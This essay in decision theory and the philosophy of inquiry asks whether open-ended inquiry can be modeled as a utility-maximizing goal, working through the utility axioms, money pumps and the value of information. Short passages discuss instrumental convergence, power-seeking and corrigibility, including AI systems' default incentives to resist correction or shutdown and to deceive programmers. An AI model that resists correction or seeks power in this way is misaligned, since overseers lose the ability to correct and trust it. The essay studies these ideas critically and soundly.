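# Can Open-Ended Inquiry Be Modeled as a Utility-Maximizing Goal?

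## What does it mean to have inquiry as a goal?

Inquiry is reasoning or gathering evidence in order to understand some question better. A person looking for lost keys is inquiring, and so is a physicist measuring how fast the universe expands. Many inquiries end when the answer is found. Open-ended inquiry has no fixed list of questions and no point at which it is complete. Phrases such as "understanding the world" usually describe a goal of this kind.

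Expected utility theory is the standard formal account of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its acts will bring about. It assigns each possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it, and the agent picks the act with the highest average, weighted by probability. This works well for goals like staying dry or making money, but it is less clear that it works for open-ended inquiry, because the inquirer can't know in advance which questions will come up, and some answers might change what the inquirer wants. The issue matters in AI safety, where much of the reasoning about advanced systems treats them as maximizers of some goal. Scientific curiosity could be such a goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists it among the values that designers might, with deliberate effort, build into a machine far more intelligent than any human.

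Guilielmo (2024), in *Inquiry, Questions, and Actions*, describes inquiry as a process in which questioning attitudes, such as wondering or being curious, guide actions toward an epistemic goal, meaning a goal that concerns what one knows or understands. Receiving information is not enough. In Guilielmo's example, a detective lies on the sofa watching soap operas while a partner phones in the latest developments in their case. The detective learns about the case but is not inquiring.

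### Credence, utility and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, or to whole histories of the world, with higher numbers for the ones the agent prefers. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible results, each weighted by how probable the agent takes that result to be if it performs the act:

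$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ given act $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to bring an umbrella. Her credence that it will rain is 0.6. She assigns utility 10 to staying dry with her hands free, 5 to staying dry while carrying the umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it.

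If the three utilities are changed to 8, 4 and 2, the ranking of the outcomes stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it. A utility function therefore has to represent the sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. One can measure these gaps by asking for the lowest chance of the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative, that the walker would accept in exchange for the middle one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces this method to Frank Ramsey and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The answer is one half with the original utilities and one third with the revised ones. Her actual chance of a dry walk is 0.4, which lies between the two, so her decision changes.

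Utility theory does not restrict what the outcomes can be. Most decision theorists today take utility to measure preference rather than pleasure or self-interest, and an agent can prefer one outcome to another because of what it ends up knowing. A utility function that gives higher numbers to histories in which the agent understands more is therefore formally acceptable, but it is hard to say which histories those are.

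### Questions as sets of answers

An inquirer's credences are most naturally assigned to the possible answers to her question. Many linguists and logicians go further and identify a question with the set of its possible answers. In one version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* attributes to Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof, the complete answers are mutually exclusive and together cover every possibility. Suppose only Paul and Nina might come to dinner. "Who is coming?" then has four complete answers: both, only Paul, only Nina, or nobody. An inquirer divides her credence among the four and shifts it as evidence arrives, ideally until one answer has all of it.

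*Good questions* (Pérez Carballo 2018) extends the idea from single questions to research agendas. It treats an agenda as a collection of questions, which amounts to one large question whose answer combines the answers to all of them. Any method for valuing a question can then value a whole agenda. This assumes that someone can say which questions the agenda contains.

Why-questions fit the scheme badly. For example, it is not obvious what the list of possible answers to "Why do the planets move in elliptical orbits with the sun at one focus?" would contain, or what would qualify an answer for the list. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that a why-question has three ingredients: the fact to be explained, a set of contrasting alternatives, and a standard for what counts as relevant. Asking why northern birds fly south for the winter when mammals and reptiles do not is different from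 asking why they fly south rather than west. The standard of relevance also varies, since the asker may want a cause, a purpose or a function. Van Fraassen held that nobody has asked a particular question until the context supplies these things.

Some why-questions may have no answer even then. Suppose ten people have untreated syphilis and one of them, John, develops paresis, a disease that some such patients develop at random. John was no more likely to develop it than the other nine, so there may be no answer to why he did rather than one of them.

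Pérez Carballo recognizes the difficulty and leaves why-questions for later work, which is reasonable for a first model. But much of what people mean by understanding consists of answers to why-questions, so the difficulty matters more for open-ended inquiry than for guest lists.

### Three examples

Counting the windows of a building is a closed inquiry. Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, imagines someone in the window business who wants to know how many windows the Chrysler Building in Manhattan has, and who stands outside Grand Central Station for an hour and counts. The possible answers are whole numbers. The counter knows before she starts what an answer will look like, and she is done when the count is right. (To get it right she must ignore nearly everything else she could learn during that hour, which Friedman takes to reveal a tension between the norms of inquiry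 and familiar norms of belief.)

Understanding the universe is open-ended. Nobody can list all the questions in advance, because many of them depend on earlier answers. For example, no one could ask why the expansion of the universe is accelerating until astronomers discovered that it was. For roughly this reason, Nicholas Rescher, whom Guilielmo quotes, called inquiry a "dynamical and ultimately incompletable process", in which both the questions and the accepted answers keep changing. Guilielmo also holds that an individual inquiry has an endpoint that the inquirer aims for from the start, even if she never reaches it. The two views are compatible if understanding the universe is more like an endless series of inquiries than one very long one.

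Unlike window-counting, the universe example also needs a standard of importance, because an agent that only accumulated truths could spend forever on trivial ones. Pérez Carballo observes that, even setting practical uses aside, a true botanical theory is worth more than true beliefs about the number of plants in North Dakota.

Finding out what is good is a philosophical inquiry, and its answer can change the inquirer's aims. Someone who wants to do good might start out thinking that only happiness matters, then conclude after years of reflection that honesty matters too, even when it makes no one happier. One could say that her goal was always to do whatever is good, in which case her utility function stayed fixed and only her credences about what is good changed. Or one could say that her goal used to be happiness and reflection gave her a new one, in which case her utility function changed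 during the inquiry.

Bostrom makes a similar distinction in humans. People want their beliefs about their own goals to change as they learn more about themselves, but they sometimes knowingly change the goals themselves. For example, someone may decide to have a child expecting to value that child for its own sake, though they don't yet. It is often hard to tell whether the moral inquirer has changed her goals or only her beliefs about them, and her outward behavior could be the same in either case.

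### Wanting an answer as a means and for its own sake

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. Friedman's window counter wants to know the number of windows for work, so her goal is instrumental. Friedman draws from this case the principle of inquiry that anyone who wants to figure out the answer to a question ought to take the necessary means to figuring it out. The principle applies whatever their reason for wanting the answer.

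Suppose the client cancels the job when the counter is halfway up the tower. She has no reason to go on if she wanted the number only as a means, but she may well finish if she also wanted to know it for its own sake. An agent with a final desire for knowledge can assign different utilities to two outcomes that differ only in what she knows.

Bostrom notes that standard models of decision-making usually assign zero value to information that will never affect a decision, on the assumption that knowledge has no value of its own. Agents for whom that assumption holds will lose interest in learning once it no longer helps them achieve their goals. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

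"Having inquiry as a goal" can also mean either valuing answers or valuing the pursuit of them. Suppose a trustworthy bystander tells the counter the number. She is satisfied if she wanted the answer, but if she loved working it out, she has lost the chance to do that. These two goals need different utility functions, and an agent with the second might even avoid being told things.

The idea of instrumental convergence, from AI safety, depends on the distinction between means and ends. It is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will seek similar means, such as survival and resources, because those means are useful for almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that such means would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will actually pursue them, and argues that the leading arguments do not establish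 that agents would disempower humanity.

Corrigibility is an agent's readiness to let its overseers correct it, change it or switch it off. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the term for AI systems that cooperate with such interventions despite default incentives to resist them. Under the original definition, as Thorstad (2026) restates it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a corrigible system must tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

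### Two readings of "modeled"

The question of whether open-ended inquiry can be modeled as a utility-maximizing goal has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading requires only that all of the inquirer's behavior maximizes some utility function. The strong reading requires inquiry to work as an explicit objective that can be stated fairly briefly, stays fixed while the inquiry proceeds, and helps an observer predict what the inquirer will do.

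A person's behavior can maximize a utility function that doesn't describe her goal. Suppose a woman counting windows counts for forty minutes, watches pigeons for ten, and goes for coffee. If we assign 1 to the exact history in which she does all this and 0 to every other history, her behavior maximizes utility. But this function only records what she did, and it doesn't help us predict what she will do tomorrow. If we instead take her goal to be getting the count right, we can predict that she will move if a bus blocks her view, start again if she loses her place, and stop once she is sure. This goal fits her afternoon less well, however, because it doesn't explain why she watched the pigeons.

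Decision theorists know a more general version of this problem. Almost any pattern of preference can satisfy expected utility theory if the options are suitably described, which threatens to make the theory empty as a standard of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory gives two responses. One is to restrict the descriptions, for instance by trading off how well a description fits the agent's preferences against how simple it is. The other is to accept the result and use the theory to organize an account of what an agent believes and wants, rather than as a test the agent could fail.

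There is also a long-running dispute about what utilities are. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a mentalistic view, on which credences and utilities are psychologically real, with a behavioristic view, on which they merely represent an agent's preferences. Okasha prefers the mentalistic view for describing agents but thinks that theories of how agents ought to choose need the behavioristic one. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even people who want psychological explanations of choice should read the preferences in these models behaviorally. The behavioristic view is separate from the weak reading, since someone who thinks that utilities only summarize choices can still want a summary short enough to predict the next choice.

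For AI systems, the strong reading is the one with practical consequences, but we can't assume that any system meets it. Thorstad notes that many arguments about instrumental convergence assume that artificial agents are well modeled as having and optimizing goals, which may not be obvious. Even if we knew that a system maximizes something, that alone might not tell us much. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but warns that the claim may have little predictive value, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they offer without substantive information about its final goals. Tarsney thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good shot at absolute or near-absolute power. The goal "understand the universe" would have to be definite enough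 for us to tell whether an agent will spend the next ten years building particle colliders or studying the history of Rome, and what it would give up to do either.

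## Can any course of inquiry be described as maximizing a utility function?

If modeling only requires that some utility function fit the inquirer's behavior, the answer is yes, and the proof takes a few lines. Let a history be the full sequence of what an agent observes and does. Let its policy be the rule, however complicated, that fixes what it does next after any history so far. Now define

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every act in } h \text{ is the one the policy picks at that point} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

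An agent that follows its policy gets utility 1 no matter what it observes along the way, so its expected utility is 1. Departing from the policy even once brings 0. Nothing scores higher than 1, so the agent maximizes expected utility at every step. (If the agent sometimes tosses a coin to decide, count every act the coin might select as one that the policy picks. The agent still maximizes $U$, though $U$ no longer explains the odds.)

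The proof doesn't depend on any facts about inquiry or intelligence, so it applies to a physicist, to someone who reads library books in order of weight, and to a machine that never moves.

Like the function that merely recorded the window counter's afternoon, this one is useless for prediction, because we have to know the policy before we can write the function down. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may like apples more, or she may assign utility 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases, and we can't tell which from the purchases alone.

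### Restrictions that restore content

The claim is more informative if we limit what the utility function can depend on. Suppose it can depend only on the final state of the world, not on how that state came about. A researcher who owns a star atlas pays a dollar to swap it for a map of ancient Rome, another dollar to swap the map for a guide to plants, and a third to swap the guide for her atlas. She knew all three offers in advance, and she prefers more money to less. No utility function over final states fits her choices, because she could have kept the atlas and the three dollars. A function over whole histories can fit them, since she may just like swapping.

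This restriction only works if the description of the end state is fairly coarse. If the description includes the researcher's diary, any preference about the past can be restated as a preference about the diary's contents. The restriction also excludes goals that people have. In the online discussion *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, one commenter observes that human values concern entire histories, since people would prevent past suffering if they could. An inquirer who cares about working things out for herself also has a preference about history.

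A different restriction is to require that the utility function have a short description. Suppose an agent makes 100 choices in a row, each between two acts. It could take any of $2^{100}$ courses, or about $10^{30}$. In any given language, 20 binary digits or fewer can describe at most about two million utility functions. If each has a single best course, they have at most about two million best courses between them, so learning that the agent maximizes one of these functions rules out nearly every course. Without the condition of a single best course, this would not follow, because the function that gives 0 to every history has a very short description and every agent maximizes it.

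Even a short function that singles out one course of inquiry can be uninformative. A commenter on Shah's essay *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019) describes a screwdriver as optimizing for passing on whatever rotational force someone applies to it. That is brief and accurate, but it adds nothing to a plain description of how screwdrivers work. The window counter's goal of getting the count right does add something, because it helps predict what she will do in situations she hasn't met yet. Human values are probably complicated, so we can't set a fixed limit on the function's length. It makes more sense to ask for a function that is short compared with the range of behavior it predicts.

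### The four axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern approached the matter from preferences rather than behavior. Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is an assignment of probabilities to outcomes. A utility function whose expected value ranks all lotteries as the agent does exists if and only if the agent's preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any lotteries A and B, the agent likes A at least as much as B, or B at least as much as A.
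- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, then it prefers a chance $p$ of A and otherwise C to the same chance of B and otherwise C, for any C and any $p$ between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other gamble between A and C.

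The theorem's outcomes can be whole histories, as they are in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023). This suits an inquirer who cares about how she spends her time.

An inquirer could violate transitivity by judging each pair of projects by a different standard. She might prefer Roman history to cosmology because it concerns people, botany to Roman history because she would get results sooner, and cosmology to botany because it is deeper. Circular preferences like these would lead someone to pay three dollars, through a series of trades, to get her own atlas back. Most people who noticed that their preferences were circular would want to fix them, so transitivity seems a fair requirement.

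Continuity is a little less obvious. Suppose she would most like to prove two theorems, would settle for one, and thinks that losing the ability to inquire would be worst of all. By continuity, there is some chance of that loss small enough that she would accept it for the sake of the second theorem. She might insist that no chance is small enough. But anyone who drives across town to use a better library already accepts a risk of this sort, so I-would-never attitudes are probably rarer in practice than in conversation. (Infinite values, which endless inquiry might seem to have, would also break continuity.)

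Independence requires that if she prefers a telescope to an archive, she also prefers a coin flip between a telescope and a microscope to a coin flip between an archive and a microscope. Bowling and colleagues show how a reasonable-looking goal can violate this requirement. In a laboratory version of their abstract example, a dangerous experiment yields one discovery and a safety score of −1, while a safe one yields no discovery and a score of +1. The laboratory's goal is to make as many discoveries as possible while keeping its expected safety score at or above zero.

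| Plan | Expected discoveries | Expected safety score | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: flip a coin between dangerous and safe | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| B: dangerous for sure | 1 | −1 | No |
| Half a chance of A, otherwise safe | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half a chance of B, otherwise safe | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

The laboratory prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. When we mix each plan equally with the safe experiment, both mixtures are allowed and the one containing B yields more discoveries, so the preference reverses. This violates independence, so no utility function represents the laboratory's goal. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that many biological drives are similar, because an animal has to keep its temperature and its exposure to predators within survivable bounds rather than maximize anything about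 them. The laboratory could restore independence by treating danger as a penalty to weigh against discoveries, but it would then have a different goal.

### Must one research program be better, worse or equal?

Completeness is the most doubtful of the four for an inquirer. Suppose she has to choose between ten years on the early universe and ten years on the fall of Rome, and after careful thought she prefers neither. She may be indifferent, or she may have what Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, calls a preferential gap. The difference shows when one option improves slightly. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains a dollar, but someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. If an extra week of telescope time wouldn't settle the inquirer's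 choice, she has a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

If she has to reply to both job offers by Friday, she will still do something, and she may pick one arbitrarily. But an arbitrary pick doesn't show that she considers the two equally good.

Preferences seem especially likely to be incomplete in open-ended inquiry, where understanding has several dimensions and there is no agreed way to weigh them against each other. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's remark that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball without being greater in some respect, such as length or mass. Similarly, a cosmological result may be more general than a historical one but less relevant to how people live. Hamidi and Deacon argue that open-ended search by its nature violates completeness. Evolution keeps producing organisms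 suited to different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, and there is no fact about which is better. This is suggestive, but evolution has no preferences, so its lack of a ranking doesn't show that an agent engaged in open-ended search must lack one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite more direct evidence about people, from experiments in which human subjects had incomplete preferences.

The construction at the start gives a utility function even to a researcher with gaps in her preferences, because it only has to match what she does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's function can't represent her, because it has to match how she compares all the options, including those nobody ever offers her. If she picks Rome arbitrarily, the construction assigns 1 to picking Rome and 0 to picking cosmology, which matches her behavior but wrongly implies that she prefers Rome. So any course of inquiry maximizes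 some utility function, even though the inquirer's preferences may not fit one.

### Do capable agents have to satisfy the axioms?

Many writers on AI safety have argued that sufficiently capable agents will end up satisfying the axioms whatever they start out wanting. According to the argument, theorems show that agents who don't maximize expected utility are liable to choose dominated strategies, which are worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. Capable agents won't choose such strategies, so they will maximize expected utility. The standard example is an agent like the researcher who paid three dollars for her own atlas. Philosophers call the sequence of trades that exploited her a money pump.

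Thornley replies that no such theorems exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result establishes which preferences a utility function can represent and doesn't involve domination. Dutch book arguments show that someone can exploit an agent whose credences violate the laws of probability, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. A commenter in *What are we assuming about utility functions?* concedes the point about von Neumann and Morgenstern but holds that other results, including the complete class theorem, do connect domination to expected utility. By that theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. Thornley answers that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. That assumption is the one in dispute for an inquirer with gaps in its preferences.

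Another money pump targets gaps directly. Suppose the researcher has a place on a telescope project. Someone offers to swap it for a place in the Roman archive, and then to swap the archive for the same telescope project with slightly less observing time. She has no preference against either swap, so she might make both and end up with a worse version of what she had. Thornley points out that she can avoid this by following a policy of never choosing something she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the original telescope project, she refuses the inferior version and stays in the archive. She loses nothing by her own preferences, because she didn't prefer the inferior project to the archive.

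Thornley proves that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. An open-ended inquirer often won't know what is coming, since later projects depend on discoveries not yet made. She could still end up worse off, but we could blame her ignorance rather than her preferences. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has defended all four axioms with money pumps, but his arguments for the other three assume completeness, so they don't apply to her either.

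I think the reply succeeds against the claim that mathematics alone forces capable agents to be maximizers, but it leaves open how they will behave. Shah argues that no coherence argument requires an agent to have goals, but expects economic efficiency to make advanced AI goal-directed by default. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, which responds to an earlier essay by Shah, accepts the essay's logic but holds that it misses an important connection between satisfying the axioms and pursuing goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that agents tend to become goal-directed, not that they must. In the other direction, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that for many utility functions, choosing in full accordance with the axioms takes an infeasible amount of computation. How closely an AI inquirer comes to resemble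 a maximizer will probably depend on how its developers build and train it.

### Inquiry without an end point

Aristotle distinguished activities that remain incomplete until they reach their end from activities that are complete at every moment. Someone who is building a house has not yet built it, but someone who is seeing has already seen. The philosopher Kieran Setiya calls activities like building "telic" and activities like seeing "atelic". Walking home is telic, because arriving finishes it. Going for a walk is atelic, because stopping leaves nothing unfinished.

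Aristotle classed learning with building, and an inquiry into a single question does seem telic, meaning that it aims at an endpoint. Open-ended inquiry has many telic parts, such as an astronomer's individual studies, but as a whole it is more like going for a walk, because the astronomer never finishes astronomy.

An agent can keep trying to get more of something forever, so maximization doesn't require an end point. Still, Abel and colleagues think that research on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from numerical rewards, has focused too much on learning that ends. In a typical case, an agent learns backgammon until it plays optimally, and then it can stop learning. They want researchers to also study agents that never stop improving, but they leave open how to evaluate them.

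A utility function can represent a love of inquiring only if it is defined over histories rather than end states. The simplest such function counts the hours the agent spends on inquiry. It satisfies all four axioms, takes one line to write, and correctly predicts that someone who loves working things out will refuse to be told the answer.

It is harder to do this with rewards that depend only on the agent's latest experience, as rewards in reinforcement learning usually do. Bowling and colleagues prove that such rewards require a fifth axiom, under which the utility of an experience $t$ followed by a history $h$ is

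$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for $t$ and $\gamma(t)$, a number from 0 to 1, is the weight on what follows. Suppose two papers are equally worth reading, so that an hour with either has the same utility. By the equation, after an hour with the first paper, another hour with it is worth exactly as much as an hour with the second. Any real inquirer would rather read something new. No reward of this kind fits her unless a record of what she has read is part of what she observes at each moment.

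Even a utility function over whole histories leaves out the questioning attitude, such as wondering, that inquiry requires, because Bowling and colleagues' histories contain only observations and acts. A person who turns pages while thinking about lunch may have the same history as one who is trying to understand. We could add attitudes to the histories, but then an outside observer would find it much harder to tell which history had occurred.

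The function also has to compare different amounts of inquiry, which someone who loves inquiring may never have done. Suppose she has three excellent hours, scored at 10 each, and could add a dull fourth hour scored at 4. The fourth hour would raise the total from 30 to 34 but lower the average from 10 to 8.5, so a function that adds the scores favors continuing and one that averages them favors stopping. She may have no preference, just as someone can enjoy a walk without thinking a longer one would have been better. And if she maximized total hours, she would give up inquiry for ten years to gain eleven more years of it later. Loving inquiry doesn't commit her to that trade, though she might accept it.

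## What is an answer worth to an agent that wants something else?

Inquiry is easiest to model in agents that don't value it for its own sake. A forecast is worth something even to a walker with no interest in meteorology, because it might change whether she takes an umbrella. Decision theorists define the value of information as how much an agent can expect a decision to improve if they learn something before making it.

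### Where the idea came from

The idea began as a puzzle about probability. Suppose a card from an ordinary pack lies face down. The probability that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. But the card has a mark on its back, and only one in five marked cards is one of these, so the probability given the mark is 1/5. Each figure is correct relative to the evidence behind it. Everyone would rather bet using the second, but it is not obvious why.

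The example comes from Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw, who published it in the journal *Mind* in 1931. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that John Maynard Keynes had already raised the puzzle and admitted that he found it perplexing. Hosiasson gave a practical answer by imagining a person who bets many times on events of the same kind and always picks the bet with the highest expected gain. If this person learns more about each event before betting, she can still make the bet she would have made anyway. She will switch only when another bet looks at least as good given what she has learned, so the sum of her expected gains can't fall.

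Frank Ramsey had reached a similar result in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages that the philosopher Brian Skyrms found in a Cambridge archive in 1986. David Blackwell extended the result to comparisons between experiments in 1951, and Leonard Savage proved it within his own decision theory in 1954. Philosophers mostly know it from a three-page note that I. J. Good published in 1967. A. J. Ayer had asked why someone betting on a racehorse should use all the evidence she has. Good replied that this follows from maximizing expected utility, and said that seventeen distinguished philosophers of science, meaning Ayer and the people who discussed his paper at a conference, had overlooked the connection. The theorem is still in use. For example, *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves a version of it as a simple case of Blackwell's result.

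### Two coins

Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, argues that these writers' main contribution was their definition of what evidence is worth, more than the theorem itself. Suppose an agent has to choose an act, and could first learn which of several possible answers $e_1, e_2, \ldots$ to some question is true. The value of information is

$$VOI = \sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_a EU(a \mid e_k) \;-\; \max_a EU(a)$$

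where $P(e_k)$ is the agent's credence in an answer and $EU(a \mid e_k)$ is the expected utility of act $a$ once the agent has learned that answer and updated its credences. The first term is what the agent expects to get if it chooses after hearing the answer. The second is what it expects to get if it chooses now.

Pérez Carballo illustrates the definition with a game. Someone tosses two coins. The first is fair, and the second has a 70% chance of landing heads. The agent has to predict how both coins land, and it gets paid only if it gets both right. A correct prediction pays nothing for heads-heads, $5 for heads-tails, $10 for tails-heads and $15 for tails-tails. If the agent cares only about money and values every dollar equally, its best prediction is tails-heads, which has a 35% chance of paying $10 and is therefore worth $3.50. Tails-tails is worth $2.25 and heads-tails $0.75.

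Before the agent chooses, a fully reliable oracle offers to tell it how one of the coins landed. Suppose it asks about the first coin. If the answer is heads, its original prediction can't win, and it should switch to heads-tails, which now has a 30% chance of paying $5 and is worth $1.50. If the answer is tails, it should keep its prediction. Both answers are equally likely, so the question is worth half of $1.50, or $0.75.

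If the agent asks about the second coin and hears heads, it again keeps its prediction. If it hears tails, it should switch to tails-tails, which then has a 50% chance of paying $15 and so is worth $7.50. The chance of hearing tails is 30%, so the question is worth 0.3 × $7.50 = $2.25.

The agent is less sure about the first coin than about the second, but the answer about the second is worth three times as much. The second answer changes the agent's mind less often, but the agent gains far more when it does.

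### Why free information can't lower expected utility

The proof is easiest to follow if we split the value of each prediction by how the second coin landed. Each entry below is the probability of that answer times the prediction's value given that answer.

| Prediction | Second coin heads | Second coin tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads-heads | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Heads-tails | $0 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
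| Tails-heads | $3.50 | $0 | $3.50 |
| Tails-tails | $0 | $2.25 | $2.25 |

An agent that chooses without asking has to take a whole row, and the best row is worth $3.50. An agent that asks first can take the best entry in each column, which gives it $3.50 + $2.25 = $5.75. The best entry in a column is never smaller than the entry in any particular row, so choosing column by column can't be worse than choosing a single row. This is true of any table, whatever the acts and answers are. If $f(a,k)$ is the entry for act $a$ and answer $k$, then

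$$\sum_k \max_a f(a,k) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_k f(a,k)$$

Savage reasoned that a person is free to ignore what she observes, so she can always do as well as she would have done without it. Asking is strictly better than not asking if some answer the agent thinks possible would make its original choice no longer the best.

The theorem is about averages, so true information can still make things worse in a particular case. Pettigrew imagines someone who knows that the weather is sunny, windy or rainy and thinks each equally likely. Staying indoors has utility 8. Going out has utility 14 if it is sunny, 6 if it is windy and 1 if it is rainy, for an average of 7, so she stays in. Then she learns that it isn't raining. Going out now averages 10, so she goes out. But it is windy, and she gets 6 instead of the 8 she would have had indoors.

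She was still right to find out whether it was raining. Doing so gains her 6 if it is sunny, loses her 2 if it is windy and makes no difference if it is rainy, so on average she gains 4/3.

### Paying for answers

Now suppose the oracle will answer both questions for $1 each. The agent should ask about the second coin first, because that answer alone is worth more than $1.

If the agent hears that the second coin landed heads, it predicts tails-heads, which is now worth $5. It then stops asking, because learning about the first coin is worth $0: if that coin also landed heads, the only correct prediction pays nothing.

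If it hears tails, it leans toward tails-tails, which is worth $7.50. This time the other answer would help, because if the first coin landed heads the agent could switch to heads-tails and get $5 instead of nothing. That happens half the time, so the answer is worth $2.50 and the agent pays another dollar. Altogether it can expect

$$0.7 \times 5 + 0.3 \times (10 - 1) - 1 = 5.20$$

dollars, against $3.50 if it asks nothing and $4.50 if it always buys both answers.

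An agent that wants something else therefore stops inquiring when no further inquiry is worth what it would have to give up, even if it is still very uncertain. What it gives up includes whatever else it could do with the time, such as making a sandwich in Pettigrew's example.

When an agent decides whether a question is worth its price, it should also count the value of the questions it could ask next. Suppose the oracle will only take the coins in order. The answer about the first coin is worth only $0.75 by itself, so an agent that considered nothing else might refuse to pay a dollar for it. But if the first coin landed tails, the answer about the second is worth $4.50. An agent that asks about the first coin, and goes on only if it hears tails, can expect $5.00.

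*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) studies agents that give up some utility to clarify their own values, and proves that a simpler rule is sometimes enough. If every step uses up the same amount of utility and each is expected to bring less than the one before, the agent should continue as long as the next step is expected to bring at least as much as it uses up. The coin game taken in order doesn't meet the second condition. Many real inquiries probably don't either, since someone may have to spend a year learning Latin before she can learn anything from an archive.

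If gathering information has no downside, an agent might never stop. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, describes an artificial case in which free information is always available and the agent can always postpone its decision. If it always accepts the information, it never acts. The theorem doesn't justify this, because it compares deciding now with deciding later, and this agent never decides.

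### When free information does harm

The theorem has several conditions apart from cost. Most exceptions are cases where the agent isn't free to ignore what it learns, or where learning has effects other than informing it.

The simplest case is a test that changes the thing tested. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. He lights it to check, so when he needs it, he is sure it was dry but can no longer use it.

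The theorem also assumes that exactly one of the possible answers is true, whatever the facts are. Pettigrew describes a handkerchief that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. If it is rose or teal, its owner will say "rose or teal". If it is ochre, he will say "teal or ochre". What he says is always true, but the two statements overlap, since both are true if the handkerchief is teal. Suppose someone can take a gamble that wins 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. Before asking, she declines, because the gamble is worth −1/3 on average. Either statement raises her credence in teal to one half, so the gamble seems to be worth +1/2 and she accepts. She would have done better not to ask, because she now always takes a gamble that loses 1/3 on average.

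Her mistake is to take the statements at face value. If she considered when the owner makes each one, she would realize that he says "teal or ochre" only when the handkerchief is ochre. She would then gamble only after hearing "rose or teal", and asking would gain her 1/3 on average. According to Pettigrew, Miriam Schoenfield showed that the best policy in general is to update on the fact that one received the evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether people can always do this, because people may not know exactly what their evidence is. For example, someone who glances at a clock with no numbers may be unable to say precisely how much she learned.

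An agent also has to trust its later self. Ulysses expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are harmless, so he arranges not to hear it, and not to be able to act on it if he does. Skyrms shows that the theorem holds as long as the agent's present credence in any claim, conditional on its later credence having a certain value, equals that value. A statement, an experience that is hard to put into words, or just more thinking can change the agent's mind.

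The choice of decision theory matters when acts are evidence about the facts. In Newcomb's problem, someone can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A good predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that he would take only that one, and has left it empty otherwise. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act partly by what it indicates about the world, so its followers take the opaque box alone. Skyrms argues that they would refuse a free look inside it, because after looking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and taking both is a sign that the opaque box is empty. The theorem still holds in causal decision theory, which evaluates an act only by what it would cause.

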